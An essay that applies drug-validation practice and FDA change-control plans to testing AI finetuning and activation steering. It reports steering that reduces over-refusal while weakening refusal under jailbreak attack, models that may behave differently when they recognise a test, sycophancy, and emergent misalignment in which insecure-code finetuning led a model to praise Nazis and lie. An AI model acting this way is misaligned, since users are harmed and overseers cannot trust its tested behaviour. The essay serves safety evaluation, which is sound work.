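A chemist can work out most of the substances likely to interfere with a drug assay from the tablet's ingredients, how the drug is made and how it breaks down. A finetune can alter any of the model's replies, and nobody has a theory that predicts which ones will change, so the developer can't list the possible side effects in advance.

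The chemist's list isn't complete either, but that is only a partial answer, because the chemist has good reason to expect few missing items. A better approach is to run a random sample of ordinary requests through the model before and after the change and look for any damage, including kinds that nobody predicted. If 3,000 requests show none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the change damages fewer than one reply in 1,000. That is useful evidence about common side effects but much weaker evidence about rare ones, because a service that answers ten million requests a day could still give nearly 10,000 damaged replies.

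Medicine has a similar problem with doctors, because no examiner can test them on every case they will meet. FDA's discussion paper therefore proposes to assess generative devices somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, by testing a range of competencies, confirming the results in more realistic settings and continuing to check devices in use. Innolitics lists ten areas for testing. One covers whether the device keeps to its intended scope, including when users try to manipulate it, without refusing too much. Another covers repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations.

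Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favors this because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could predict. For a behavior intervention, the trade makes sense when the possible harm is slight and reversible. A developer can withdraw a change if monitoring shows that it has made the model worse at arithmetic, but withdrawing it can't take back instructions for making a weapon that the model has already given out.

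### Models and users that respond to the test

A language model may recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a tablet has the same composition whether or not an analyst is testing it. The model's users may also look for ways around the safeguards that the developer tested.

Shadow deployment, a method in FDA's discussion paper, could reduce the first problem. Innolitics explains that the device processes real cases while its outputs are recorded but not used in patients' care. A developer could similarly send copies of real requests to the steered model and score replies that no user ever sees. The model would receive the same input as in normal service, so the wording of the requests could not distinguish the test from normal use. However, real traffic may contain few harmful requests, so the developer would still need artificial ones to test the protected behavior.

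Attackers are a greater difficulty, because they search for failures. If a jailbreak succeeds on 1% of attempts, the model will refuse 99% of the time in a test with one attempt per request, but an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Laboratories sometimes face deliberate evasion too, such as food adulteration, but ICH's specificity experiments are designed for impurities that arise from manufacture and decay. Adversarial robustness therefore needs its own tests, with a stated number of attempts and level of skill, and a pass applies only to attacks of that kind.

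### Process validation

Pharmaceutical companies also have to validate their manufacturing processes. A process changes the material that goes through it, so this is a closer parallel to an intervention than validating an assay. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) replaced a guideline from 1987. FDA defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from design through to commercial production, to establish that a process can consistently deliver a quality product. A Taylor & Francis textbook on injectable medicines sets out the three stages:

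1. *Process design.* The company defines the commercial process, using what it learned during development and while scaling up production.
2. *Process qualification.* It confirms that the process, as designed, can manufacture the product reproducibly.
3. *Continued process verification.* It keeps checking during routine production that the process remains under control.

A developer could treat a finetuning recipe the same way. During design, the developer would find out which parts of the recipe affect the result, such as the proportion of harmful requests among the training examples. During qualification, they would fix the recipe, run it several times with the examples in different random orders, and test every resulting model against the same criteria. Verification would continue as long as the recipe was in use.

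The older, less demanding approach to process validation usually required a company to produce three consecutive batches that met the quality standards. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that three good batches don't show how likely future batches are to pass. If one batch in five is defective, a company still has a 51% chance of producing three good ones in a row. Three successful training runs would be equally weak evidence for a recipe.

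How well this template fits depends on what the developer intends to reuse. A drug company makes many batches, and they vary. A developer who releases one finetuned model can test that exact model, and every copy will have the same weights. Variation between training runs matters much less in that case, but it matters a great deal if the developer plans to apply the recipe to each new model or publish it for others to use.

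### Predetermined change control plans

Process validation concerns consistency and doesn't directly address the tradeoff between a target behavior and a protected one. A scheme for AI in medical devices comes closer to doing so. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the intended changes and their tests in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

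The FDA issued nonbinding guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists a small number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states whether the changes will be automatic or manual, whether they will reach every device or only some, and how often they will happen. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

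The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the people developing the software, and should generally collect it at different sites from the training data. The protocol fixes the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, and how the manufacturer will check that an improvement in one area doesn't cause an unacceptable decline in another. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause lay outside the plan.

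In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect. The manufacturer can also use it to justify a trade-off between benefits and risks, which a measurement guideline does not provide for.

### A plan for reducing over-refusal

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the over-refusal problem. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

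| | Patient monitor | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | False alarms | Refusing harmless requests |
| Protected behavior | Detecting real instability | Refusing harmful requests |
| Required improvement | A significant fall in false alarms | A significant fall in harmless refusals |
| Limit on damage | Sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's | Harmful compliance within a set margin of the original model's |

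For a chatbot, the description of modifications might be "Every three months, finetune the model for all users to refuse fewer harmless requests that contain alarming words." The protocol would specify the test requests, the scorer and the margin, such as a rise of at most one percentage point in harmful compliance.

Suppose the developer tests 2,000 harmful requests. The original model complies with 40. The finetuned model refuses 20 of those but complies with 30 that the original refused, for a total of 50. Harmful compliance has risen by 0.5 percentage points, half the permitted amount. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the true rise could exceed the one-point margin. If the protocol requires the whole interval to lie below that margin, the change fails and the developer keeps the old model.

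The choice of baseline also affects whether testing catches gradual changes. The FDA expects a manufacturer to compare each new version of a device with both the original and the previous version. If a developer compared each quarterly finetune only with the previous one, five updates could each pass while adding 0.8 points to harmful compliance, for a total rise of four points.

In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The change therefore doesn't conform to the plan and needs a new application. A developer who replaced the judge model between the baseline test and the retest would break the plan in the same way, and might mistake a difference between the judges for an effect of the finetune.

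In the patient monitor example, the retrained software also unexpectedly predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no tests for it. Similarly, finetuning a chatbot against over-refusal might make it more willing to discuss medication. The developer would need a separate validation before offering the chatbot for medical advice, even if its answers looked good.

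The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how they would return to an earlier version. To undo steering, the developer only has to set its strength to zero. Undoing a finetune requires restoring the old weights, and nobody can recall copies of the new weights that people have already downloaded.

A patient monitor has a narrow intended use, so the manufacturer knows which kinds of damage to look for. The plan fits a general chatbot less well because a chatbot has hundreds of uses, so "within the intended use" rules out very little. A developer could narrow the claim, for example by validating the finetune only for English text conversations without access to other software and treating everything else as untested.

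Experience with these plans is also limited. Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use them, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### Rules for generative models

European regulators have taken a more restrictive approach to AI in drug manufacturing. In July 2025, the European Commission published for consultation a draft of Annex 22, an addition to its rules on good manufacturing practice. For applications critical to patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allowed only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative models, including large language models, in these applications. In less critical applications, a qualified person would have to be responsible for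 checking that the output was suitable.

The draft's rules on test data would be easier for an AI developer to adopt. They required companies to keep test data out of training, and normally to keep people who had seen the test data from working on training the model. A small team that both writes the finetuning examples and picks the test requests may unintentionally make the two alike, even if no request appears in both.

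FDA's discussion paper is more flexible about generative models. According to Innolitics, the manufacturer would test the final product as users will encounter it, because testing the underlying model alone would not be enough. For a steered chatbot, this would mean testing the vector together with the system prompt and any filters. A language model could act as a judge if it were independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer, as a human expert would have to be. After a modification, the manufacturer would repeat the original tests and compare the results.

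The paper also raises the question of what should happen when the developer of the underlying model changes it, since the device's manufacturer may have no part in that decision. A company that finetunes or adds instructions to another developer's model through an online service is in the same position. Innolitics recommends negotiating for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It had earlier suggested running a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes.

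## Experiments on steering: side effects, controls and dose

Goyal and Daumé tested whether steering can reduce over-refusal without weakening correct refusal. They built steering vectors with five methods and applied them to four models with publicly downloadable weights and 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the attack test, they put each of 25 jailbreaks before each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 cases. Every other evaluation used 500 test requests. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, rated the replies, and the safety score is one minus its harm rating.

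### Damage that appears only under attack

The vectors usually reduced over-refusal. On the harder of two test sets, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 43% of harmless requests before steering. The best method raised this to 100%, while the worst lowered it to 22%. A reply counted as compliant if it contained no stock refusal phrases, so some of the gain could come from indirect refusals.

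The table gives the safety scores before steering and the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Ordinary harmful requests: before | Change | Under attack: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
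| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserved refusal of ordinary harmful requests. Whether a developer should agree depends on the acceptance criterion. In the larger Llama model, the simplest method (subtracting one average activation from another) lowered safety from 0.97 to 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant, but the harm rating more than doubled, from 0.03 to 0.07. If safety could fall by at most 0.01, only 9 of the 20 combinations of model and method would pass, even before allowing for sampling error, and none would pass under attack.

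The paper's text gives the attack results as relative drops, which makes them look larger. It reports a drop of 35% to 55% for the larger Llama model, where the 55% is a fall of 0.30 from a baseline of 0.55. The range for Qwen, 20% to 30%, leaves out the smallest drop, 0.05. A developer whose criterion is in percentage points needs the absolute figures.

The method that did the least harm to the larger Llama model also lowered compliance with harmless requests to 22%. A weak intervention can look safe because it does little of what the developer wanted, so a protocol needs to set a minimum improvement as well as a limit on damage.

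Adding examples of correct refusal to the training data made little difference. Under attack, the larger Llama model lost 0.28 with the simplest method, whether or not the training data included them. With the method that removes whatever the over-refusal direction shares with genuine refusal, the loss was still 0.25.

Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' activations in two dimensions and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay close to harmless requests. Their explanation is that a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken ones. The plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Goyal and Daumé suggest that developers could include jailbreaks when tuning the vector, but warn that this may not protect against new attacks.

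A similar failure occurred without an attacker in a second experiment, which steered models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned. With no passage, the larger Llama model's accuracy changed by between −0.06 and +0.03. When the passage was on the same topic but irrelevant, such as one about the 1996 basketball championship for a question about the 1994 championship, accuracy fell by 0.21 to 0.25 from a baseline of 0.46. Models that read search results often encounter irrelevant passages, so a test of the protected behavior should include difficult but ordinary inputs as well as jailbreaks.

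### A blank for steering

These results show what changed after steering, but not whether the vector's particular direction caused it. Pushing the activations far enough in almost any direction will disturb the model, so researchers need a control, usually a random vector of the same length.

Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, however. A model may be very sensitive to one direction and barely react to another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched vectors by how much they changed the model's output on neutral prompts unrelated to the behavior. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

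KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability the original model gives a possible next token x, q(x) is the steered model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. If steering turns an even choice between two tokens into a 71–29 split, the divergence is about 0.10. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until its average divergence lay between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at any behavior scores, so the tuning could not favor the vector under test.

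They then tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared it with 960 control directions, 320 of each kind:

- *Random directions* can point anywhere in the activation space.
- *Subspace directions* are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomized directions* use the same training pairs as the real vector. The real vector averages the differences between sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples. For a control, the researchers randomly reverse the sign of each difference before averaging.

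They wrote down the pass criteria before seeing the results. The vector's average effect had to beat each kind of control at a significance level of 0.01, after correction for three comparisons. Its effect on the items where it worked worst also had to beat the controls'. This second rule resembles a limit on damage, because a good average can hide questions on which steering backfires.

The real vector raised the anti-sycophancy score by an average of 4.23 over 128 test items. The score compares the model's preference for two fixed answers.

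| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls above the real vector | Corrected p-value | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | Pass |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | Fail |

The p-value before correction is (1 + the number of controls that equal or beat the vector) / (1 + the number of controls). For the sign-randomized directions, this is 5/321, or 0.0156. The formula also determines how many controls a study needs. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 of each kind, but the smallest possible corrected p-value was then 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have passed at 0.01.

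The vector failed the worst-item test against all three kinds of control, so it failed overall. On the seventh-worst of the 128 items, steering moved the score by 1.5 in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues caution that they had not measured how reliably a good vector would pass the worst-item test, so the failure isn't evidence that the vector has no specific effect.

### Why the sign-randomized controls were hard to beat

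Randomly reversing the signs of the training pairs' differences often produces a control that points in nearly the same direction as the real vector, even though the reversals should remove the connection with sycophancy. Suppose each difference contains a component along a shared direction and some unrelated variation. Random reversals partly cancel both, leaving a short vector that the researchers then scale up to match the required KL divergence. If the shared component was a large part of each difference, it is usually still a large part of the scaled control.

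Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Luo and colleagues derived an approximation for how widely the controls' similarities to the real vector will spread:

standard deviation of cosine similarity ≈ A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for training pair i, u is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms means root mean square. The numerator is the typical size of a difference along the real vector, and the denominator is the typical size of the whole difference. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more examples won't solve the problem by itself.

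For this vector, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. A quarter of the sign-randomized controls had a similarity to the real vector above 0.5, and the four that outperformed it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Some of the controls therefore contained much of the vector they were meant to exclude.

Luo and colleagues discovered this overlap after the planned analysis and did not use it to overturn the failure. The statistical test can still be valid if each pair's sign was arbitrary under the null hypothesis, but the overlap limits what the test can distinguish. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of similarities with any control of this kind. Computing them takes only a few calculations on stored activations.

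The random controls produced an average effect of 1.12, or 26% of the real vector's, even though they were almost perpendicular to it. Among all the controls, directions with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that the vector's direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) ran similar controls on a broader set of behaviors, with 20 directions of each kind for each of 109 steering settings. The real vectors shifted behavior by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the controls averaged close to zero. For sign-randomized controls, that near-zero average is weak evidence, because a control is as likely to point against the real vector as along it, and the two effects cancel. A comparison with the strongest controls is more informative. The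 real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its sign-randomized controls in 79 of the 109 settings, but in only 17 of 32 for one Llama model.

### Positive controls and known additions

A failed test is hard to interpret if nobody has shown that a good intervention can pass it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls, where they expected a clear effect. They steered models to continue English text in French, using 512 test items and 999 control directions of each kind. This steering passed every rule in both a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen.

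All three passes depended on the assumption that the signs within training pairs were interchangeable. None held when the researchers allowed for a modest departure from that assumption. A developer could report such a pass, but should report the sensitivity analysis with it.

They also built artificial directions with known alignments to the direction that raises the anti-sycophancy score fastest, to find the test's detection limit. When a direction had to beat the 95th percentile of all three kinds of control, the test detected an alignment of 0.20 but missed 0.15. The real vector's alignment was 0.154, near the detection limit. The comparison is approximate because this experiment used fewer controls and a different pass rule from the main audit. Against random directions alone, the main audit's threshold corresponded to an alignment between 0.05 and 0.07.

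### Contradicting users who are right

A vector that makes a model contradict its users will reduce sycophancy, but it may also make the model contradict users who are correct. Luo and colleagues checked for this with 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways.

In all four combinations, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score by more than the preset limit when the user was right. The model had probably become more contrary rather than more truthful. A study that tested only cases where the user was wrong would have missed this drop and reported all four combinations as successes.

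Next, the models answered in their own words, and three people rated 1,368 of the responses. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points in the DeepSeek model. In Qwen, the share rose by only 1.6 points and did not pass, although steering had improved the model's multiple-choice score. Testing how a model chooses between two supplied answers is evidently an incomplete substitute for testing the behavior users see.

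### The judge that failed calibration

Each model had 960 control directions, each with its own set of responses, so people could rate only a fraction of the responses. Luo and colleagues planned to have a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model label the rest if it first agreed well enough with the human ratings. They required a macro-F1 of 0.80, but the Gemma model scored 0.562.

F1 measures how well a judge handles one category:

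F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of the judge's labels in that category that are correct. R is recall, the share of the true cases in that category that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

Human raters classed 1,141 responses as factually correct, 146 as false, 34 as mixed and 47 as unresolved. A judge that labeled every response "correct" would agree with them 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.23 because it would miss every case in the other three categories. The Gemma judge's macro-F1 for factual correctness was 0.405, and its F1 was zero for at least one of the main categories the raters used.

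The failed calibration didn't affect the human results, but it led Luo and colleagues to report the judge's 246,528 labels only as description. They could say whether steering had increased correct answers, but not whether, in free text, the real vector had increased them more than the control directions had.

This is how a calibration rule should work. Without one, the researchers would have been strongly tempted to use a large set of consistent labels. The result applies only to this judge, its instructions and these short responses, so it doesn't show that language models are generally poor judges.

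### Steering strength as dose

The steering strength α has no natural unit. With the simplest method, Goyal and Daumé selected strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for their four models, but the Gemma model at 5 did not necessarily receive a larger dose than the Llama model at 1, because the vectors and the activations they change differ in length between models. The strength of 5 is also outside the search range reported in the paper, which would confuse anyone trying to repeat the work.

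Raj reports a relative strength instead:

η = (length of the added vector) / (typical length of the activation)

If the activation typically has a length of 50 and the added vector has a length of 10, η is 0.20. η allows rough comparisons between layers and models. KL divergence measures how much the vector changes the model's output, so it accounts for how sensitive the model is to a particular direction. A developer could easily report α, η and the KL divergence together.

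Stronger steering generally brings more side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of each adjustable method across a wide range. Larger intended effects generally came with a larger average loss on 11 other measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

Very weak steering sometimes improved a score. For example, a few vectors slightly raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test, and the gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector. An improvement at one strength is therefore poor evidence that stronger steering will be harmless. The nearest equivalent to a laboratory method's range is the interval of strengths that produces enough of the intended effect while keeping every protected behavior within its limit. A developer would have to test several strengths in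 that interval, including both ends.

### Limits that hold on new data

Raj looked for such strengths in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He steered seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, up and down, which gave 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. For each one, he chose the layer where steering worked best. Then, among the strengths that kept losses within a fixed limit, he chose the one with the largest effect. He tried limits of one, three and five percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. On each test, the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit, not only the average.

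He then fixed the settings, tested them on new questions, and did not retune them after any failure. ICH asks for the same separation between tuning and testing when a method relies on a statistical model.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with any usable strength | Those that passed again on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

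The intended effects were stable, averaging 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on the new data. Most failures occurred because settings exceeded the limits on damage. At one point, 23 of the 24 settings kept their intended effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit on all three tests.

Part of the problem was probably that the tests had too few questions. Two of them used 1,500 each. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 75 of those questions, with gains and losses equal on average. There is no real loss, but the lower end of the confidence interval will be about one point below the observed change, so the setting will fail a one-point limit roughly half the time. It also has to pass all three tests. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may reflect sampling error as well as real damage. A developer who wants a strict limit needs a much larger test.

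Choosing a steering strength by its test result also makes that result too optimistic. Someone who tries several strengths and keeps the strongest that passes will sometimes keep one that passed by luck. This is a good reason to require a second test on fresh data, even when the first test was large.

The limits protected only what the three tests measured. With the three-point settings, accuracy on a small set of 64 mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 percentage points, though only 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a loss. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more at higher relative strengths.

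Steering affected open-ended answers less predictably. Raj had a judge model rate responses to 24 prompts per behavior from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Steering refusal down lowered it from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering it up also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose by about the same amount whether it was steered up or down.

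Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of matched responses before scoring because each contained a response that was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. Seven of these sets involved steering one Llama model to refuse less. Removing them makes sense for comparing the content of completed answers, but a formal validation should count the unfinished responses as failures, because a user would receive a useless reply. Raj also did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

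### Plain prompting as the comparator

A developer can often change a model's behavior by adding an instruction to its prompt. If an instruction works as well as steering and has fewer side effects, there is little reason to steer. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for 23 methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to make the model include a given concept in its answers. Another language model wrote the instruction for each concept in the prompting baseline.

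They scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2, and averaged the losses on the 11 side-effect measures after putting them on a common scale. One of the strongest steering methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points in the larger model, with an average loss of 12% of each measure's range. Several steering methods produced more of the concept than prompting did, but all of these also caused more side effects.

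The average gives all 11 measures equal weight, which few developers would do. Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of cases for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

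Over-refusal is such a case, because compliance with harmful requests matters far more than a small loss of fluency. The task also favors prompting, since language models are good at following an instruction to mention something. The result might differ for reducing over-refusal, so a developer should include the best available instruction in the validation study and test it with the same requests, scorer and limits as the steering vector.

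The researchers chose each method's main strength using the full set of English evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make the results look better than they are. They kept that strength when they tested Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, most methods still produced the concept, but 11 of the 13 caused a larger loss of relevance than in English. On a two-point scale, the loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 for the simplest steering method and from 0.11 to 0.20 for prompting. A developer who confirmed only that the intended effect carried over to Korean would have missed this damage.

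The scorer was GPT-4o-mini. An earlier study with the same instructions found a correlation of 0.58 between its scores and those of human raters, about the same as between two human raters. That study used five people and 30 responses each, so the evidence for the scorer is modest.

### Forecasting side effects

Developers can't test for every possible side effect, so a forecast of the likely ones would help them decide where to look. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how steering one behavior affected others. They used 67 behaviors, from giving examples to recognizing harmful intent, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They applied each steering vector at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every response on all 67 behaviors.

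Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect. On average, steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, mostly on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Many of the changes were part of a single pattern in which the model's answers became more elaborate or more terse.

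The effects were often asymmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where steering towards each behavior in a pair significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs.

A low cosine similarity between a new vector and the model's refusal direction is not reliable evidence that the vector is safe, though some researchers treat it that way. Cosine similarity is the same regardless of the order of the vectors, so it cannot predict an effect that changes sign when the two behaviors are swapped. In these models, it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not reliably predict the effect on refusal.

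Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast from unsteered responses alone:

1. They train a linear map W, which predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering will take place.
2. For each behavior j, they train a probe rⱼ, a direction in the later layer that indicates how strongly the behavior is present.
3. For a new steering vector vᵢ, they calculate Wvᵢ, its expected effect at the later layer, and compare it with each probe. The forecast is the dot product of Wvᵢ and rⱼ. A positive value predicts that the behavior will increase.

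For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was less useful for predicting size. Looking at which behaviors had proved sensitive to other vectors was a better way to find the largest side effects.

The forecast needs fewer than 2,100 unsteered responses per model, while the full measurement needs about 128,000 steered ones. A developer could use it to choose which interferences to test first, as a chemist does with knowledge of how a drug breaks down. It can't justify skipping a test, because it gets the direction wrong in roughly a quarter of even its strongest predictions and covers only behaviors that someone has named and can score.

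The scores are also uncertain. Two judge models from different families agreed closely with each other. But when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 important behaviors, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, the researcher's ratings met the planned standard for agreement with the judge on only four behaviors.

### From chat to agents

Developers usually choose a steering strength by testing single replies in a chat. Many then run the model as an agent, which works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine. The agent's prompt contains tool descriptions, formatting rules and the results of earlier steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the same strength has the same effect in both settings.

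He measured the response at several strengths in each setting, fitted an S-shaped curve and found the half-effect dose, the strength at which the curve reaches its midpoint. Pharmacologists use the same quantity to compare drugs. Some vectors reduced refusals, and others induced a behavior.

| Model and purpose | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as an agent | Agent dose / chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
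| Llama, 8 billion: induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen, 3 billion: induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo, 7 billion: reduce refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, 7 billion: induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, 12 billion: induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 7 billion: reduce refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

The last row is the most worrying for over-refusal. A strength of 10 is well below the half-effect dose in chat but well above it when the same model works as an agent. A developer who cautiously chose that strength in chat would reduce refusals much more than intended after deploying the model as an agent.

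A researcher who tested the agent at only one strength could report that the agent setting amplified steering or weakened it, depending on the strength. For the larger Qwen model's other vector, the effect in the agent setting was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. In all five cases where Pinto checked this ratio, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

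Very high doses can also distort the result. In one OLMo test, the model's text became incoherent at the highest strengths and the measured effect collapsed. The fitted curve put the half-effect dose 20.4 higher when the model acted as an agent than when it did not, but the points where the data crossed the halfway level put it 3.6 lower for the agent. Pinto excluded the case from his conclusions under a rule fixed earlier.

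The evidence that some models need a higher dose as agents is weak. It comes from one Llama model, and the confidence interval extended just below zero when Pinto applied a stricter rule about which strengths to include. Three models clearly showed the opposite shift.

He also tried to predict the shift without running the agent tests. His measure had ranked the earlier models perfectly, but there were only four of them, and later five. For the Gemma model, he recorded in advance a prediction that the agent would need a higher dose than the chatbot, but it needed a much lower one. Until someone finds a reliable predictor, a developer has to measure the response again in the setting where the model will work.

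### Larger models and other behaviors

Most of the models in these experiments had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest, used in one part of Luo and colleagues' study, had 27 billion. A developer can't use these results to estimate how much safety a large commercial model would lose under the same kind of steering. Larger models might separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly, or side effects might be harder to notice in their more fluent answers.

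Differences other than size also matter. Even among the four small models that Goyal and Daumé tested, the loss of safety under attack ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Before steering, the smaller Llama model resisted attacks far better than the larger one. A straight line fitted to such results would be a poor way to predict the next model's result.

Results for one behavior are equally hard to extend to another. The detailed comparison with 960 control directions used one sycophancy vector at one layer of one model. The comparison with prompting tested mentioning concepts, which is very different from deciding whether a request is dangerous. In Raj's free-text test, the same procedure worked for sycophancy but failed for hallucination.

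Small experiments can still justify a requirement. If ordinary safety tests miss serious damage in four different models, a developer needs evidence before assuming that those tests would reveal it in a fifth. The acceptable loss, the range of steering strengths and the number of test requests have to come from work on the model that people will use. For a closed model, only the developer and people it allows to access the activations can do that work.

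## Experiments on finetuning, editing and unlearning

Finetuning, editing and unlearning change a model's weights, unlike steering, and can have side effects on the model's responses to unrelated requests.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer Python coding requests with code containing security flaws that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect, in which narrow training produces broad misbehavior, is called emergent misalignment.

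### Insecure code and its controls

The original study had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misbehavior in the original tests, so training on code alone didn't explain the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding.

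A test limited to coding would have missed the misaligned answers to general questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of bad answers to coding requests, which the training examples taught, rose from 3% to 52%, and the share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 4.0%. ICH's rule about validating on independent samples would not have helped, because a new sample of coding requests would not test general questions either.

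The reported rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

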